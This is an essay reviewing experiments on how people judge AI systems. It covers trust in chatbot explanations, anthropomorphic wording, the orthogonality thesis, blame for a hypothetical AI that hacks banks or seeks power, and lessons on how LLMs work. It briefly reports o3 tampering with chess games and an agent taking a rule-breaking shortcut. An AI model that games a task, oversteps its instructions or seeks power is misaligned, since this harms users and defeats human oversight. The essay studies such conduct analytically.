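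Vafa and colleagues then asked which of eight models best matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, ranked first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when mistakes counted 99 times as much, as they would if people used a model only when they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly. The researchers conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence. But the scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they were based on the small model's estimates of what people would believe about an unnamed LLM. The reversal is therefore only a weak reason to worry about capable models.

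The result is also old for a fast-moving field. Today's leading models are unlikely to fail at the arithmetic in these examples, and people have had more than two years to get used to chatbots. Vafa and colleagues expected the way people generalize to change and recommended measuring it again over time. The problem may remain, because people have few chances to learn where a model fails if it rarely does. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier study of how people picture AI partners, found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

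*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people respond more to how often a system fails than to which tasks it fails on. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complicated ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward for a successful diagram.

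Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails where people succeed is harder to predict. The difference between 23 and 25 cents was small enough to be due to chance.

These participants bid only slightly less for a tool that failed more often. To someone who doesn't mind risk, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. Bids fell by only six cents, although the tool's apparent value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool. Still, the experiment suggests that showing people a failure rate doesn't ensure that they will take it fully into account.

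### Long answers and confident readers

Chatbots also explain their answers, which should help people decide whether to believe those answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does. In the study, 301 people read LLMs' explanations of their answers to test and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

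To measure discrimination, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right answer had received the higher confidence. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs. For people reading the standard explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

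People were also badly calibrated, usually overconfident. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants may have expected a chatbot's usual accuracy, which could explain some of their overconfidence but not why they could barely tell good answers from bad ones.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't improve their discrimination. It was 54% for the long versions and 57% for versions of about nine words, which gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People seem to have treated length as a sign of knowledge. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly weren't clearly better at judging the answers.

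Expressions of doubt worked much better. People's confidence dropped when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. However, people didn't get more of the multiple-choice questions right themselves, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one.

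Even a perfectly candid chatbot would leave people with errors they couldn't detect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, models are usually more confident in the right one in 70% to 85% of pairs. In its example of a model at that level, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% requires withholding more than half of the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models also overestimated which tasks they could complete and stayed overconfident even after repeated failures, though some improved a good deal.

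More recent research also finds that models' unclear wording is a problem. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. When the statement was false, most of the ways models objected didn't reliably convey that it was false. Models often phrased the objection indirectly or mixed it with agreement. Someone who asks a chatbot about a false rumor that an AI escaped its laboratory might therefore be corrected without noticing.

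### Feeling that one understands

An entirely true explanation can still do harm, because it may leave people thinking they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the classic experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes, people felt sure they knew how things like bicycles and zippers work, but their confidence fell sharply when the researchers asked them to explain in detail.

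The illusion is normally harmless, since people can use a zipper without understanding how it works. It matters more when someone uses their supposed understanding to decide what to believe. "It just predicts the next word" can feel like a complete account of a chatbot until someone asks for the details. People can also defend such an account against contrary evidence. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding.

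Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested the illusion with an AI system that came with explanations of its decisions. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, users felt they understood the system after reading the explanations, but they predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Participants in the feed experiment got no explanations and often predicted well. The systems were too different to compare directly, but the two results show that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction.

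*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports a similar result for AI systems that answer questions about pictures. It tested whether plain-language explanations helped people work out what such a system couldn't do. Participants struggled to use them to build an accurate mental model, even in a case the researchers considered simple. An explanation of one answer may sound plausible without showing where the system would fail.

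People can check their own understanding in the same way, by making a prediction before they see the result. Someone who thinks they know why chatbots invent sources could guess how many of 20 references from a chatbot without web access will be fake, then ask for the references and look them up. If the guess is far off, they have learned something they wouldn't have learned by rereading an explanation.

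Getting an explanation from a chatbot may strengthen the illusion. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group had first put the questions to a customized ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group had read the same answers without a chatbot, and a third had received no answers. The chatbot group had the largest gap between its predictions and its later ratings. It also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that had read the answers without a chatbot.

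Both groups received the same words, so the difference must have come from the chatbot itself, the act of asking it, or chance, which is a real possibility with only about 34 students in each group. The questions also weren't about predicting an AI system. But if the result holds up, someone who asks a chatbot how chatbots work may come away more confident in the answer, and less able to explain it, than someone who reads the same paragraph on a web page.

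## Experiments on wording, stories and the minds people ascribe to AI

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, found that people on average think a more intelligent machine is also a more moral one. They ran nine studies with 3,895 people, mostly British, and registered their plans in advance.

### Tom and OmegaAI

In one study, 695 people read about either an imaginary man called Tom or an imaginary AI called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had found the character to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and then rated the character on seven-point scales. In other studies, the character began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent, OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning and Tom by taking a pill. In both designs, people rated the more intelligent version as more moral, although the description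 of its intelligence didn't mention morality.

"Moral" might only mean that OmegaAI knows what people consider wrong, and a more capable system could well know that better. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as understanding norms, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which for a con artist would be the ability to defraud people.

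People still expected better motives. In the last study, 365 people used sliders to rate how a leap in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. The table shows the average expected increase divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much their answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Quality | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
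| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, because a more capable agent could do more harm even if it is less likely to want to. People who expected its motives to improve more tended to expect a smaller increase in danger.

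The effect on perceived danger was inconsistent, however. Higher intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies, less dangerous in two, and made no clear difference in at least two others. Myers and Everett worry that people who believe in moral machines will underestimate the risks, but participants in their own studies expressed both this belief and a good deal of fear.

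### Does intelligence bring good goals?

Myers and Everett compare their participants' belief with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people, without any ill will.

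Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis claims only that an intelligent agent with any given goal is possible, not that every design works with every goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes some people who warn about AI for moving from "unfriendly AI is possible" to "unfriendly AI is likely". Even if the thesis is true, intelligence and good behavior could therefore go together in the systems that companies sell. Myers and Everett report that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this to deliberate safety training. If they are right, their participants' belief is roughly correct for current products, but it would be wrong for a powerful model whose developers had skipped that training.

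Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape human control assumes general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A person raised to count grains of sand all day could ask whether this was worth doing, and a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to ask the same about making paperclips.

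Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that being able to reconsider a goal isn't the same as having a reason to change it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would normally make fewer of them if it adopted another goal. Dung also considers two views about ethics that together seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to behave well. The first is that there are objective moral truths, which a superintelligence could presumably discover. The second is that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must feel some motivation not to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward the first view and 41% the second.

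Dung answers that the second view only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the view implies that its judgment wasn't sincere, but not that it would have stopped.

This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't tell us how likely bad goals are. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a reason to expect an intelligent machine to have some values, but they need not be good for people, just as a tiger's intelligence serves the tiger's needs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that goals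 learned in training can carry over badly to new situations, but finds no known case close to the kind that would cause a catastrophe.

Expecting a more intelligent AI to have better motives is therefore not a simple mistake. But the people who expected this went well beyond what they had read, which described OmegaAI's capabilities but not its training or past behavior. Nobody can check their answers, because OmegaAI is fictional and has no actual motives.

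### Changing the words

Critics of anthropomorphic language worry that words such as "hallucinate" and "think" mislead people about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change readers' opinions. They made two versions of published articles about LLMs or recommender systems, differing only in wording. Readers of one version were told that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version had "the mechanisms behind them".

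Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one version. The questions covered who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a reading test, which left 718 for this comparison.

Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that a treatment did nothing. When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Readers of the two versions of the recommender articles assigned responsibility in much the same way, even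 though the plain version described companies as influencing people and the anthropomorphic version described the systems as doing so.

For LLMs alone, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive. The articles were neutral explanations of the technology, so the experiment can't show whether it matters if a journalist writes that a model "lied" rather than "gave a false answer". Wording may matter more in such reporting, because "lied" suggests that the model meant to deceive, which the evidence leaves open. Reading such language for years could also have an effect that one session doesn't. Other researchers have tried videos that openly present AI as a machine, a tool or a companion, which is a stronger treatment than changing some phrases.

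Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably (overwhelming evidence) and had less confidence in safety testing (strong evidence). However, these readers had no comparison group, and the questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, which could explain some of the drop in confidence. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their beliefs about losing control of AI changed, although those are the beliefs one would most expect such articles to change.

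Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms. Their results fit that view, but they measured only whether opinions changed, so the catastrophic articles might have corrected people who were too trusting or frightened people who had been about right.

### A financial adviser called David

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) appears to contradict this. In the study, 1,256 people asked a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the adviser, which varied in whether it had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a warm, human writing style or a machine-like one. Participants then rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

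The eight versions made no clear difference to trust, although the researchers conclude that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by raising trust. The versions had a small effect on how human the adviser seemed. The human writing style raised that rating by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the name David raised it by less than 0.01.

The conclusion rests instead on a comparison of people who found the adviser more human with people who found it less so, whichever version they had seen. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.218 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and each extra point of that trust with 0.320 points less perceived risk, which implies a reduction of about 0.07 points through trust. But among people who trusted its competence equally, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.154 points more perceived risk. Overall,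 people who found the adviser more human considered its advice slightly riskier, by about 0.08 points for each point of human-likeness.

The link through trust was stronger for people who said they knew little about finance. Designers of such advisers have reason to worry about this, since novices are least able to spot bad advice. But people may have called the adviser human because they already trusted it, in which case making it seem more human would not increase trust.

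The findings of Reani and colleagues are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues. In both experiments, the randomly assigned human-like features had little or no direct effect on attitudes. The link with trust appeared only when Reani and colleagues looked at how human the adviser seemed to each person. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and someone might trust a friendly chatbot's investment tip without changing their mind about whether humanity could lose control of AI. Because Reani and colleagues didn't compare people's ratings with the investment's actual risk, a lower rating could be a better or a worse judgment.

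### Who caused the bank hack?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants the AI's aims, so they didn't have to guess them. Their story about an AI that hacks bank accounts has three versions. In the first, a user orders the hack, which is misuse. In the second, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to get it by hacking. In the third, the AI decides on its own to seek power and reasons that money would help. The last two are forms of misalignment, in which an AI acts in ways that people didn't intend. Between 52 and 56 people read each version, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

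| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whoever had chosen to hack. The ratings in the last two rows are almost the same, although an AI that seeks power on its own is far more alarming than one that takes a criminal shortcut to a goal somebody gave it. The ratings may still be sensible, because the AI did equal damage in both stories. Asking people what the AI would do next, or how to prevent a repeat, would better show whether they saw the difference.

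In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, participants gave the person a causal score of about 92 and the AI less than 30. They held a human even more responsible than an AI for the same choice. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, the user's ratings fell but the AI's hardly changed.

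They also tried describing the AI as two parts, an LLM that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the user's causal score fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Describing a system's parts, as many lessons on how AI works do, may therefore change how people judge someone outside the system. But the two scores come from separate experiments, and the people who read about the two parts were on average almost eight years older, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

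A participant couldn't be wrong about this AI's goals, because the story stated them. In a real incident, people often disagree about the system's goals. By Dennett's standard, a goal ascribed to a system should help predict its behavior. Researchers could show people the record of a real agent that took a shortcut that broke a rule, ask them why it did so, and have them predict whether it will stop when its instructions forbid the shortcut. Running the agent with those instructions would show whose predictions were right. None of these experiments asked for such predictions.

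### One victim or many

Stories that don't mention an AI's motives can also change how worried people are. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk. The risks included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. The researchers wrote two versions for each risk, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem. They measured participants' concern before and after reading.

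All the stories raised concern, and those about an individual raised it slightly more. The difference was 0.06 points on the concern scale and was statistically significant (p = 0.016). People also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Whether people felt the risk was controllable accounted for almost none of it.

The statistics had slightly less effect, although they should usually have counted for more as evidence. One victim shows that a harm can happen, but figures on its scope also show how widespread it is, so they would normally be more useful to a reader trying to match concern to the size of the problem.

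The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was hypothetical, whereas the others came from news reports. A writer can make an event vivid whether or not it has happened, so readers can't judge how likely an event is from how vivid the story feels. Suppose a reader's concern is 70 out of 100 for a well-documented danger and 30 for a speculative one, and equally vivid stories add ten points to each. The reader is more worried but no better at distinguishing between the two dangers. If only the speculative danger gets a vivid story, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30.

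Software can now write such stories for each reader. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system on stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite security. This made the risks feel closer than an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The experiments weren't about risks from AI, and they measured how close a risk felt, not how accurately people judged its probability. The same method could presumably make an unlikely AI disaster feel close too.

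The paper on the vividness experiment acknowledges that raising concern can go too far and takes no position on whether more concern is good. Vivid stories can legitimately be used to show how serious a harm is. Someone who knows that deepfakes exist, for example, may learn from a story what they do to a victim. That can justify more concern about each case, but the reader still needs figures to judge how many cases there are.

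## Trials that teach people how a system works

A lesson is a stronger way to change how people picture AI than changing a few words in an article, because it openly tells them what kind of thing the system is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how each of three short lessons, based on Dennett's three stances, affected people's beliefs and behavior.

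### Machine, tool or companion

Each lesson was a video of less than five minutes. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and a short account of how LLMs learn from data. The machine video, based on the physical stance, showed how an LLM generates text. The tool video, based on the design stance, covered the tasks LLMs are good for. The companion video, based on the intentional stance, presented LLMs as possible social partners with intentions. In November 2024, 470 American adults with no background in computing watched one video or none. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

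Only the companion video changed these ratings. People who watched it gave LLMs an average of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else, and the difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. The machine video may have made no difference partly because there was little for it to correct. People outside the companion group gave an average of only 1.62 to a set of capacities that included having intentions and free will.

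People who watched a video were surer of their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47). Since two of the three videos hadn't changed the ratings, some viewers presumably became more confident in what they already believed. They may have gained good reasons for those beliefs, or they may have overestimated how much they understood. Viewers of the machine video also felt more positive about LLMs than people who saw no video, and more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they want. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that teaching people how models work will make them warier.

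In August 2025, Chen and colleagues studied the behavior of 604 new participants, some of whom first watched the same videos. Everyone answered eight hard two-choice questions using responses from an imaginary LLM called Theta. Half of the responses were correct, and half contradicted themselves. One first said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and later said that the authorities had banned diving there.

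The videos didn't affect how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was about 75% of the time in every group. But people who had watched the machine video distinguished somewhat more sharply between consistent and self-contradictory responses. They agreed with 87% of the consistent ones and 57% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with averages of 85% and 62% across all participants.

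This result comes closest in these trials to showing better discrimination, but participants were telling good reasoning from bad, not true answers from false. Theta's self-contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones, so distrusting them, though sensible, couldn't by itself help anyone reach the right answer. Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), although that difference could be due to chance. A careful reader can spot a contradiction but needs outside knowledge to spot a false answer that is internally consistent.

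Using Theta, a faulty system, for a few minutes also changed some people's beliefs. It lowered their opinion of LLMs, which the machine video hadn't done. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta to answer the questions rated LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.41, against 5.83 for those who hadn't yet used it. The drop was similar among viewers of the tool video. It is doubtful that using Theta made people's opinion of LLMs more accurate, because it failed much more often than a real chatbot does.

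### Cards about risks and cards about causes

The machine video explained how LLMs work, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a lesson about how LLMs fail. Zhou and colleagues came closer to that comparison in their experiment on health chatbots. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a set of cards. Each risk card named a risk, showed an example of a bad reply to a health question, and explained what was wrong with it. In one example, a person says they and their partner want to start a family, and the chatbot gives advice for "you and your husband".

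Some of these participants also read mechanism cards before the risk cards. The mechanism cards explained, for instance, that LLMs generate text from probabilities and can't easily trace where a statement came from, and linked each fact to the risks it helps cause. The risks came from either a general list or one specific to health. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations, in which GPT-5.2 answered questions on subjects such as arthritis and loneliness. They also rated their trust in LLMs for health information.

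The cards reduced trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Adding the mechanism cards lowered it by a further 0.21 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant in one test (p = .071) but was just significant in another (p = .046). Using health-specific risks lowered trust by 0.26, which was significant (p = .021). These last two effects are nearly the same size, so the results don't show that relevance matters and mechanism doesn't. The experiment leaves open whether explaining the causes has a small effect on trust or none.

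Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards, particularly the mechanism cards, to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an LLM. Someone who knows why errors happen should be better able to tell where to expect them. But confidence was 3.85 among people who read cards and 3.97 among people who didn't, a gap that could be due to chance, and the mechanism cards had no significant effect on confidence (p = .773). In their comments, one participant concluded that AI can't be trusted at all. Many resolved to be careful and to verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

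Lower trust and unchanged confidence could be good or bad results, depending on whether people's initial trust and confidence were justified. Someone who is wrongly sure of when to use a chatbot for medical questions ought to lose confidence. Zhou and colleagues measured how sure people felt, but not whether their decisions were right.

In the group that saw no cards, the people who scored lowest on a two-question AI quiz trusted LLMs most and felt most confident about when to rely on them, which suggests they were too sure. The cards reduced trust most among low scorers, which brought them closer to the high scorers. Confidence rose only among high scorers and fell most among people who said they don't enjoy hard thinking.

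Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten such comparisons, so a few would be likely to look significant by chance. The link between quiz scores and changes in confidence (p = .001) would remain significant after correcting for this, but the other two (p = .033 and p = .019) would not. That link suggests that people need some background knowledge to turn a warning into a decision, and that a few cards on mechanism are too little to supply it. However, the study did not assign people to know more about AI, so high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways. We can also only assume that the high scorers' level of trust was the right one.

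Both kinds of card had side effects. One participant read an example in which a chatbot mentioned a user's age and concluded that the chatbot was secretly collecting data. Another took a privacy example to mean that an AI could retrieve real people's medical records. The mechanism cards sometimes contradicted participants' experience. One participant objected that LLMs do sometimes name their sources, which is true of products that search the web. A card that describes only the underlying model can seem wrong to people who know the product, and they may doubt the rest of the lesson.

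The risk cards contained examples but no rates, and no group received the mechanism cards alone, so the experiment tested mechanism only as an addition to anecdotes. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably say how often a prompt leads to harm, since people can ask an LLM anything and the answers vary. That is fair for health advice in general, but researchers can count failures on a defined task, as they did when they had models play chess. A card could then report the number of failures and the test conditions.

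### Playing the part of the model

People may learn more about a mechanism by working through it. Fan, Ge and colleagues (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026) built a tutorial called LLMimic, in which the player takes the role of the model. In the pretraining stage, the player picks the next token and sees a penalty rise after a wrong choice. The player then learns to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally earns a reward for choosing the better of two acceptable replies. The tutorial takes about 15 minutes. In December 2025, 141 American adults played it while 133 others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

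Afterward, the players reported higher AI literacy, scoring 55.22 compared with 51.44 on ten statements rated from one to seven. The difference is more than half a standard deviation, a respectable gain for 15 minutes. But the players rated themselves, and self-ratings can differ widely from test results, as Bryson Gillette's poll found. People who have just finished a tutorial on how LLMs work also have an obvious reason to say they understand LLMs better.

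Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the people who watched the history video. The difference between the two drops was not significant. Without the comparison group, Fan and colleagues might have concluded that learning how models work makes people trust AI less. They suggest that trust fell in both groups because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

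Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels in New York while promoting certain ones as "featured". No real money changed hands. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the comparison group (p = .045). The drop in the share of people persuaded is smaller than the drop in odds. For example, if half of the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been.

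The reduction appeared in all three situations, including the request for a charity donation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, similar to the skepticism that worries misinformation researchers. They also see signs of discernment. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages are weak evidence of discernment because they leave out everyone who refused to pay, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

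Fan and colleagues also take it as encouraging that players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the comparison group did (6.17 against 5.31), but this could equally be a bad sign. They count hotel recommendations as an ethical kind of persuasion. Yet when they used software to classify the chatbot's sentences, its most common persuasive technique was biased presentation of information, followed by claims of scarcity. A lesson in how LLMs produce persuasive text should perhaps have made players rate such a chatbot as less truthful.

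It is also unclear which part of the lesson made people harder to persuade. Neither self-reported literacy nor trust accounted for the effect, and people who reported higher literacy were no harder to persuade. Besides explaining how LLMs are trained, the tutorial included examples of manipulation, had players generate persuasive messages about losing weight, and demonstrated how LLMs use emotional appeals. A lesson on sales tactics that didn't explain how LLMs work might have made people just as resistant. Fan and colleagues could test this by repeating the trial without the material on persuasion.

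### The greenhouse effect in 400 words

Researchers have tested lessons on mechanism for much longer in climate education. The best-known series is Ranney and Clark's seven studies in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, which began with a survey. Their explanation of global warming goes roughly as follows. The Earth absorbs visible sunlight and emits the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases let visible light through but absorb infrared, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. When people add more of these gases, the energy takes even longer to escape, and the Earth warms.

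In the survey, 12% of participants said that gases trap heat, 3% named the greenhouse effect, and nobody correctly described how gases absorb light. Yet 80% accepted that the Earth was warming. Most people had reached the right conclusion without knowing the mechanism, presumably by believing scientists or others they trusted. People who knew more were slightly more likely to accept that the Earth was warming, with a correlation of 0.22.

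| Study | Participants | What they received | Acceptance of global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 park visitors and college students in San Diego | Survey only | 80% accepted it |
| 2 | 126 students in California and Texas | 400-word explanation | Rose by 14% of the possible gain |
| 3 | 80 students, online | The same explanation | Rose from 6.20 to 6.54; 6.44 after about four days |
| 4 | 38 online workers | The same explanation | Rose from 6.3 to 6.6; still 6.6 after about five days |
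| 5 | 63 high school students | 45 minutes of lessons on the mechanism, plus six statistics | Rose by 15% of the possible gain; 6% after 34 days |
| 6 | 38 online workers | Seven representative statistics | Rose from 6.4 to 6.8 |
| 7 | 104 students | Two or eight misleading statistics | Fell from 6.5 to 6.2 after two; 5.9 after eight |

Scores are on a nine-point scale, and the "possible gain" is the distance from the average score to the top of the scale. These results are useful, since reading 400 words takes about two minutes. But across the studies that taught the mechanism, the typical gain in knowledge was 41% of what was possible, about three times the gain in acceptance.

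Ranney and Clark wanted to show that facts about climate science can change the minds of people whose politics incline them against it. In the fourth study, conservatives gained about as much as liberals. The study had 38 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but conservatives showed no sign of moving in the opposite direction.

The fifth study is the most relevant to whether people should learn mechanisms or outcomes. All the students learned the mechanism. Half also estimated six climate statistics and then saw the true figures, while the other half did the same with statistics on other subjects. After 34 days, the students who had seen the climate figures had kept more than twice as much of their gain in knowledge of the mechanism. Seeing figures that show something is happening may give people a reason to remember why it happens.

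### Figures that inform and figures that mislead

Participants in the sixth study guessed seven climate figures and then saw the correct ones, without being taught the mechanism. They learned, for example, that Glacier National Park had about 150 glaciers in 1850 and 25 at the time of the study, and that 11 of the 12 years from 1995 to 2006 were among the 12 hottest on record. Their acceptance of global warming rose by 15% of the possible gain, about as much as in the studies that taught the mechanism. Ranney and Clark had found no effect in an earlier version with Berkeley students, but a later repetition produced a somewhat larger gain.

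The 400-word explanation raised people's ratings of their own knowledge from 4.5 to 5.6 in the third study, while the seven statistics lowered them from 5.2 to 4.2 in the sixth. People learned from the statistics too, but having to guess the figures first showed them how far off they were. Guessing is therefore useful in any lesson, because an explanation alone doesn't show people what they would have got wrong.

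The seventh study used accurate but misleading figures. Ranney and Clark do not publish the figures they showed participants, but they give a similar example, that the Earth cooled by 0.2°F between 1940 and 1975. This was a small dip in more than 130 years of warming. Participants who saw two such figures became less sure that the Earth was warming, and those who saw eight ended up even less sure. The group that saw eight rated its own knowledge at 2.9, while the group that saw two had rated its own at 5.0 before seeing any figures. The participants were students at one of the country's most selective universities, and Ranney and Clark spent an hour afterward correcting the false impression.

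Accurate figures therefore moved people toward the truth or away from it, depending on who had picked them. The same could happen with AI. A reader who learns only how often o3 tampered with its chess games will get a different impression of language models from one who learns only DeepSeek R1's much lower rate, though both figures are correct. To avoid being misled, readers have to ask what happened with other models and other prompts.

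A good explanation of the greenhouse effect might also protect people against misleading statistics. Ranney and Clark expect it to, because people who deny global warming have no equally good explanation to offer. The prediction is reasonable, but none of the seven studies tested it. Researchers could test it by teaching the mechanism to half of a group, showing everyone a mix of representative and misleading figures, and seeing whether those who were taught it were better at telling the two apart.

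### Is it the mechanism that changes minds?

In most of their studies, Ranney and Clark compared the same people before and after a lesson. Participants can often guess what a researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. Ranney and Clark checked for this by skipping the pretest for some participants, and they point out that the gains lasted for days or weeks. Still, a before-and-after comparison can't show that teaching the mechanism had more effect than any other serious text about the climate would have.

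*Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020, *Public Opinion Quarterly*) compared explanations of how global warming works with descriptions of its consequences. In the first study, 140 people read about the greenhouse effect, read about the harm that global warming could do, or read nothing. Belief in human-caused warming averaged 5.91 out of 7 among those who read about the greenhouse effect, 5.79 among those who read about the harm, and 6.00 among those who read nothing. These differences were small enough to be due to chance (p = .72).

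Rotman and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from an indirect effect, that explaining the mechanism works. People who read about the mechanism were somewhat more likely to say that the study had changed their understanding, and people who said so believed in global warming more. The link between changed understanding and belief was strong among conservatives, for whom each extra point of changed understanding went with half a point more belief. It was close to zero among liberals, who mostly believed already.

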